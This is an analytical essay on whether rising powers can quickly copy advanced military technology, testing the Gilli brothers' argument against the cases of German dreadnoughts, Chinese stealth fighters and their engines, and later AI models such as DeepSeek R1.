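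Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years. By 1910–11, German companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. Krupp's six-inch armour gave about as much protection as eight-inch British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 percent of their shots and the Germans with 2.3 percent, which the brothers take as a sign that the two fleets had similar technology.

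China began work in the late 1990s on a fifth-generation fighter, a combat aircraft that combines stealth, advanced engines and fused sensor data. The benchmark was the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. China drew heavily on foreign technology and expertise. It built Russian fighters under licence, learned from Israeli experts and obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters.

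China commissioned its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. About twenty years after the project began, the brothers still judged it inferior to the F-22. Its exposed engine nozzles and the small wings near its nose made it easier to detect. Its engines were a bigger problem. China spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft entered service with a weaker substitute. China had also struggled with an older generation of aircraft. At one point, the engines in its version of the Russian Su-27 fighter reportedly needed an overhaul after every thirty hours of flight, compared with four hundred for the original.

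To consider whether a more advanced country would have done better, the brothers look at what it would cost the United States to make its own F-22 again. Production ended in 2011, and a 2017 study for the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. That is a high figure for a country that had the designs and had built the aircraft only six years earlier. However, the estimate doesn't separate lost know-how from the ordinary expense of reopening a factory, or show how much more a country would pay to start from nothing.

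### How good is the test?

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the article later that year, but some of its weaknesses are visible in its own evidence.

The effect of complexity is hard to isolate with only two cases, because a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in many other ways, and so did the countries building them. The brothers say that Germany and China both started with low absorptive capacity. But Germany already had Krupp's steelworks and an excellent chemical industry, which the brothers credit for much of its success. China in the 1990s could build only combat aircraft of old Soviet design. Its weaker starting point might explain much of the difference.

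Japan is a better comparison, though the brothers mention it only briefly. By 1912–13, after years of buying and studying British ships, Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, it was a world leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet according to the political scientist Stephen Brooks, the F-2 fighter Japan developed from the American F-16 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. This result is harder to blame on a weak industrial base, because Japan was far more advanced when it developed the F-2 than when it built the battleships.

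The contrast between three to five years and twenty is also less dramatic than it looks, because the F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the project to entering service. Fighters now take longer to develop than battleships once took to build. A fairer comparison is between each imitator and the country it copied. On that measure, China saved no time and built a worse aircraft, which still supports the brothers' argument.

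But China may not be such an easy case for cyber-espionage. By the brothers' own dates, China was testing the J-20 in 2010, between the second and third of the big thefts. They also argue that early design choices largely determine how well a weapon performs. If so, much of the stolen data probably arrived too late to shape the airframe, though it could still have helped with the engines and electronics.

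Much of the evidence on the J-20 is anonymous or indirect. The brothers rely on unnamed Chinese sources for the claim that China rushed the aircraft into service and for some of the details about its engines. Chan's 2018 South China Morning Post report, *Why China's first stealth fighter was rushed into service with inferior engines*, gives the same account, citing two unnamed military sources. There is also some public evidence, since three of the four J-20s that performed at a Chinese air show in November 2018 had gone back to Russian engines.

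The evidence on electronics is weaker. The brothers had little information about the J-20's radar or how it combines data from its sensors. Chinese media had reported problems with its flight-control software, which is easier to write, so they inferred that the radar and sensor software was probably no better. That is a sensible guess, but it isn't based on observing how the aircraft performs.

The brothers miscalculate China's saving per aircraft. They put it at 14 to 20 percent, based on an estimated $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, but those figures give 16 to 30 percent. They are right that a lower price doesn't help much if the aircraft is also worse, and that fixing its faults would add to the cost. But 30 percent would be a substantial saving, and the price of each aircraft may not show what China saved on research, where copying should help most.

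The brothers argue that a rising power can't copy advanced weapons at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, because it first has to become a first-rate arms manufacturer. They do not claim that China must fail. Mauro told Gady that the most common objection came from political scientists, who think that a determined state will find a way to build the weapons. He replied that determination cannot replace experience, which takes a long time to gain.

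A rival may also find it cheaper to destroy advanced weapons than to copy them. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro accepted the objection as valid but noted that China was building its own carriers, fighters and attack submarines, so either it doubted that missiles were enough or it was wasting its money.

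## Does the argument hold for China's later aircraft and for artificial intelligence?

### Objections to the China article

Robert Farley, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, was an early admirer of the China article. He wrote in The Diplomat that it could overturn scholarly thinking about how military technology spreads. If the brothers were right, the first country to field a weapon might now keep its lead longer than in the past. Farley thought this might even change the debate about the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war, because that debate usually assumes that the rising power will catch up in weapons.

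Farley then debated the article with the brothers over several pieces. He argued, among other things, that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The brothers answered in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that stealth had spread remarkably little. A Soviet physicist had explained in a scientific journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors had published on the subject since the 1980s. Russia and China had examined the F-117 that crashed in Serbia. Yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had a bomber like the American B-2 or, in the brothers' view, a fighter like the F-22.

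They added that a second-best stealth aircraft may be worth little, because it has to evade the enemy's best sensors and tiny defects can give it away. This is a good answer if the enemy is the United States, but a weaker one for most of China's other possible opponents, which have fewer and older sensors. Stealth is also a matter of degree. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the radar energy an aircraft reflects, a rule Gilli and his colleagues later applied to drones, so a fighter that reflects ten times as much as an F-22 can be detected at about 1.8 times the distance. That could decide a fight with an F-22, but the less stealthy fighter would still be very hard for an ordinary air defence to detect.

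The brothers accepted that a country can partly make up for poor stealth with jamming, planning and clever tactics, as Serbia did in 1999. They suggested that Russia may have designed its Su-57 fighter to force close combat, where American aircraft have less of an advantage. China's J-20, by contrast, had no cannon and its engines were too weak for close combat, so China was competing with the United States where the United States was best.

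Gady's objection about cheap anti-ship missiles raises the question of whether China needs to match American weapons at all. Mauro told him that the United States can also force rivals to spend heavily, as its B-1 bomber had forced the Soviet Union to do on air defences. Gilli and Gilli had argued more usefully in their article that countermeasures can cancel an enemy's advantage, but that a state needs its own aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines if it wants to use force far from home.

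That distinction also weakens Mauro's remark that China must either doubt its missiles or be wasting its money. China could trust its missiles to keep American ships away from Taiwan and still want carriers for the Indian Ocean. The distinction also limits the argument's use to defence planners, because if China mainly wants to keep American forces out of the western Pacific, it may succeed without building an equal to the F-22.

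Horowitz, who also disagreed with the brothers about suicide bombing, responded to the article with Shahryar Pasandideh in the autumn 2019 issue of *International Security*. The brothers replied in the same eight-page exchange.

The brothers also cite the Soviet Union against the view that a determined state will manage to catch up, because it couldn't keep pace with American military technology from the late 1970s onwards. This is weak evidence, since the Soviet economy was stagnating and the country may have lacked the money. China is a better test because it had both the money and the will in 2019 and has kept spending since.

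### China's fighters since 2019

Engines were the weakness the brothers stressed most. They quoted three specialists on the Chinese defence industry, Tai Ming Cheung, Thomas Mahnken and Andrew Ross, who thought that Chinese engines were one to two generations behind and that "the near-term prospects of narrowing this gap are poor".

For fighters, that forecast was too pessimistic. Most of China's J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show had Russian engines, but at the 2021 show China flew J-20s with Chinese ones. The new engine was an improved WS-10, from the same family as the engines that had reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours. China has since used WS-10s widely in its older types of fighter too. The brothers had also read China's purchase of 24 Su-35 fighters from Russia in 2016 as a sign that it couldn't build an equivalent. China is not known to have made a purchase on that scale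 since.

The J-20 was meant to have a more powerful engine, the WS-15, which should let it cruise faster than sound without an afterburner. A WS-15 exploded on the ground in 2015. In 2023 a Chinese engine specialist said publicly that its developers had solved its main problems, and photographs later that year appeared to show a J-20 flying with it. So China probably has a working WS-15. How long the engine lasts between overhauls is not public, and short life was one of the main faults of the earlier engines.

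Airliners offer some indirect evidence about reliability, because their engines must run for thousands of hours and satisfy a civil regulator. Girishankar and colleagues (January 2026) wrote that China still could not produce a certified jet engine, despite its progress in AI, robotics and quantum computing. China's C919 airliner uses engines from an American and French joint venture. Fighter engines don't need to meet the same standard, but the contrast suggests that jet engines remain unusually hard for a country near the front in many other technologies.

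#### Carrier aircraft

The brothers' other example of failure was the J-15, a carrier fighter that China developed from a Russian prototype it had bought from Ukraine. Its engines were so weak that it could take off from a carrier's ski-jump ramp only with half its fuel or just four missiles. Chinese media called it a "flopping fish". After several fatal accidents, China began looking for a replacement.

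In September 2025, Gilli shared a report on social media that an improved J-15, the stealthy J-35 and a radar aircraft had all taken off from and landed on China's newest carrier, the *Fujian*. He added no comment. The report cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, which cited the Chinese navy. The *Fujian* launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults, which can get a heavily loaded aircraft into the air from a short deck. China therefore solved much of the J-15's problem by building a better ship. The brothers' theory barely covers this kind of solution, in which a country makes up for a component it can't build well by changing another part of the system.

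#### The J-35 and the tailless prototypes

The J-35 gives China a second type of stealth fighter. Its prototype first flew in 2012, and China showed a version for its air force at Zhuhai in November 2024. By 2025, outside estimates of the J-20 fleet ranged from just over 200 to about 300, while the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s in total. The brothers asked whether China could match the F-22's quality and said much less about numbers. But a slightly worse aircraft in much larger numbers could still be a serious problem for an opponent.

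On 26 December 2024, observers filmed two new Chinese combat aircraft in flight, one in Chengdu and one in Shenyang. Neither had a vertical tail. In one of their more speculative claims, the brothers had suggested that China gave the J-20 small wings near the nose because its flight-control software wasn't good enough to fly a stealthier shape. Tailless aircraft are harder to keep stable and depend even more on software, so if the brothers were right about the J-20, Chinese software has improved a great deal.

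Most other claims about these two aircraft are guesses from photographs. The larger one has three engines, which is very unusual for a fighter. Its designers may have wanted more range and electrical power, or they may have lacked an engine powerful enough for two to be sufficient. Flying a prototype doesn't show that China is ahead of the United States, which had flown experimental aircraft for a successor to the F-22 by 2020 without showing them to the public. In March 2025 the United States chose Boeing to build that successor, the F-47.

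Neither the J-20 nor the J-35 is known to have been used in combat. The nearest evidence comes from May 2025, when Pakistan used Chinese-made J-10 fighters against India. American officials told Reuters that the J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-made Rafale. That was a strong result for an older Chinese design, though long-range missiles and good information about where the Indian aircraft were may have mattered more than the fighter itself. The result provides almost no evidence about Chinese stealth, because the J-10 is not a stealth aircraft.

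### Does catching up late refute the argument?

The brothers' claim was about speed and price, and Andrea told Gady that some countries might catch up with time and effort.

The record mostly supports the argument about the speed of imitation. Mauro said that China had been working on fighter engines of the WS-15's type since the 1980s, so it took roughly forty years to reach the WS-15. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22 and lacked its intended engine for at least another six years. Germany, by contrast, matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years.

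A theory that allows for both failure and slow success is hard to disprove unless it sets a deadline. The brothers wrote that China would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon". A reader in 2019 could reasonably have taken that to mean longer than the five or six years it took China to replace its Russian fighter engines, put a stealth fighter on a carrier and fly two tailless prototypes. The brothers explained why China was behind better than they predicted how long it would stay behind.

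The brothers' own theory could explain the faster progress. A country needs a long time to build the laboratories, factories and skilled workforce for its first stealth fighter, but it can reuse much of that capacity for the next one. The US Navy declared its carrier version of the F-35 ready for operations in 2019, and the J-35 was flying from the *Fujian* six years later, half the gap between the F-22 and the J-20. The comparison is rough because a trial launch doesn't show that a squadron is ready for war, and nobody outside China knows how stealthy the J-35 is. Still, it suggests that the barrier the brothers describe is highest for newcomers. China was no longer a newcomer by 2025, so evidence from the J-20's early years may be a poor guide to the country's next aircraft.

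Comparing development costs would be the most direct test, but there is very little evidence because China doesn't publish what it has spent on the J-20, the J-35 or their engines. If China had developed them for a quarter of what the American programmes cost, that would seriously weaken the brothers' argument, even though China took decades.

### What Gilli has written about AI

The brothers mentioned AI twice in the China article. They first brought it up after discussing computer-aided design, which they thought could not replace an engineer's experience. They wrote that AI and machine learning seemed to have the same limits, and could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them.

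The brothers discuss artificial intelligence in the conclusion. They wrote that armed forces that wanted to put AI into weapons would have to invest heavily in many disciplines and learn by trial and error. More autonomy would mean more software and hardware to integrate, so they expected copying to become even harder. They left open whether new technology might transform production itself, and called this the key question for the future.

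In August 2019, Gilli and Gilli presented the paper *Military Power in the Second Machine Age* at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for military AI. That December, their *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019) addressed the idea that AI, quantum computing and 3D printing would give countries without an old defence industry a cheaper way to threaten NATO. They considered the worry legitimate but thought NATO's competitors faced greater difficulties than NATO did. They advised NATO members to experiment with the new technologies early so that they could integrate them later.

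Mauro also co-wrote *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of AI strategy for the alliance, with Andrea as lead author. The general in charge of NATO's transformation command wrote the foreword.

All of this came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Mauro doesn't seem to have revisited the subject in public since. His social-media posts from the autumn of 2025 are about other technology topics, such as a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia and a European plan to make Chinese investors share their know-how.

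Horowitz has long expected AI to spread differently. In a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he argued that military AI could spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, and more slowly if armed forces had to develop it themselves. The brothers quote an earlier warning from him that commercial technology could make military technology "increasingly 'lootable'". He worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden. The ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* treats AI as a general-purpose technology, which affects national power through the whole economy as well as through particular weapons.

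### Copying a model

Whether Horowitz or the brothers are closer to the truth depends on whether a country is trying to copy an AI model or a weapon that uses one, which are very different products. Gilli has not applied his theory to today's AI models, so this comparison is not his.

AI models have spread very fast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download and run. On several tests of mathematics and programming, it roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier. OpenAI had by then announced a stronger successor, so DeepSeek was still behind, but by far less than the twelve years between the F-22 and the J-20.

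Part of the reason may be distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can learn from the public models those systems are built on. An engineer could watch an F-22 fly a thousand times and learn very little about how to cast its engines' turbine blades, whereas a model's answers contain a good deal of the skill that a rival wants to reproduce. The rival can pick up that skill without knowing how the original developers produced it, so the developers' tacit knowledge protects them much less.

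OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models in this way. Copying alone would not explain DeepSeek's speed, because the company also developed efficient training methods, which it published and other developers adopted.

Absorptive capacity still matters, because a company needs many chips and skilled engineers to train a leading model, even with another model's answers to learn from. Unlike most countries, China has such companies. But the brothers' claim that know-how spreads too slowly to be useful fits AI badly.

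They had also suggested that copying is hard in civilian industry, citing Google's and Microsoft's struggles to match Apple's phones and tablets. This was a strange example even in 2019, when most of the world's smartphones ran Google's Android software. AI models are now a much bigger exception to the idea that copying is hard.

### Building a weapon around it

A country that has a good model still has to make it work inside a weapon. The model needs data from sensors, enough computing power on board and a way to operate when the enemy jams its communications. Engineers have to test how it behaves in conditions that its training didn't cover, and commanders have to decide what it may do without human approval. The brothers wrote about this kind of integration, which a country still has to do after downloading a model. Slow doctrine and procurement, which Raska described, can cause further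 delays.

China's plans follow this order. Its armed forces first set out to acquire modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and then to connect them with digital networks. They call the next stage "intelligentization", which means using AI to automate operations and help commanders make decisions. AI would have much less to control without the aircraft and the data links.

How hard the integration is depends on the weapon. An autonomous fighter that flies alongside manned aircraft has most of the problems of an ordinary fighter and some new ones. A small drone is far simpler, even one that uses image recognition to steer itself the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts off its operator. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones like this. People who expect AI to spread quickly are often thinking of such weapons. The ChinaTalk interview connects AI in Ukraine with "precise mass", the use of cheap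 but accurate weapons in large numbers.

Some military uses of AI need little more than computers, data and trained staff. An intelligence service, for example, can use a model to translate intercepted messages or look for flaws in an enemy's software. In such uses, a country whose models are a few months behind might be only a few months behind in military capability. The brothers' argument should therefore hold best for AI inside complex aircraft and ships, and worst for AI used only on computers.

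### AI and creativity

The claim that AI can only assist human creativity is now hard to defend. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs without human help. AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had left open.

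These proofs don't show that AI can replace tacit skill in manufacturing. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can make a huge number of attempts and quickly find out which ones fail. But an engine maker has to cast the blade, run the engine for hundreds of hours and work out why the blade cracked. Much of what its best workers know is tacit, so a model has no written record of it to learn from.

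AI could still weaken the brothers' argument by shortening that process. Better simulations might rule out bad designs before anyone builds them, and a model analyzing thousands of test records might detect patterns that an experienced engineer senses but can't explain. Showing that AI had this effect would require a case in which a newcomer to jet engines used it to build a reliable one in a few years instead of a few decades.
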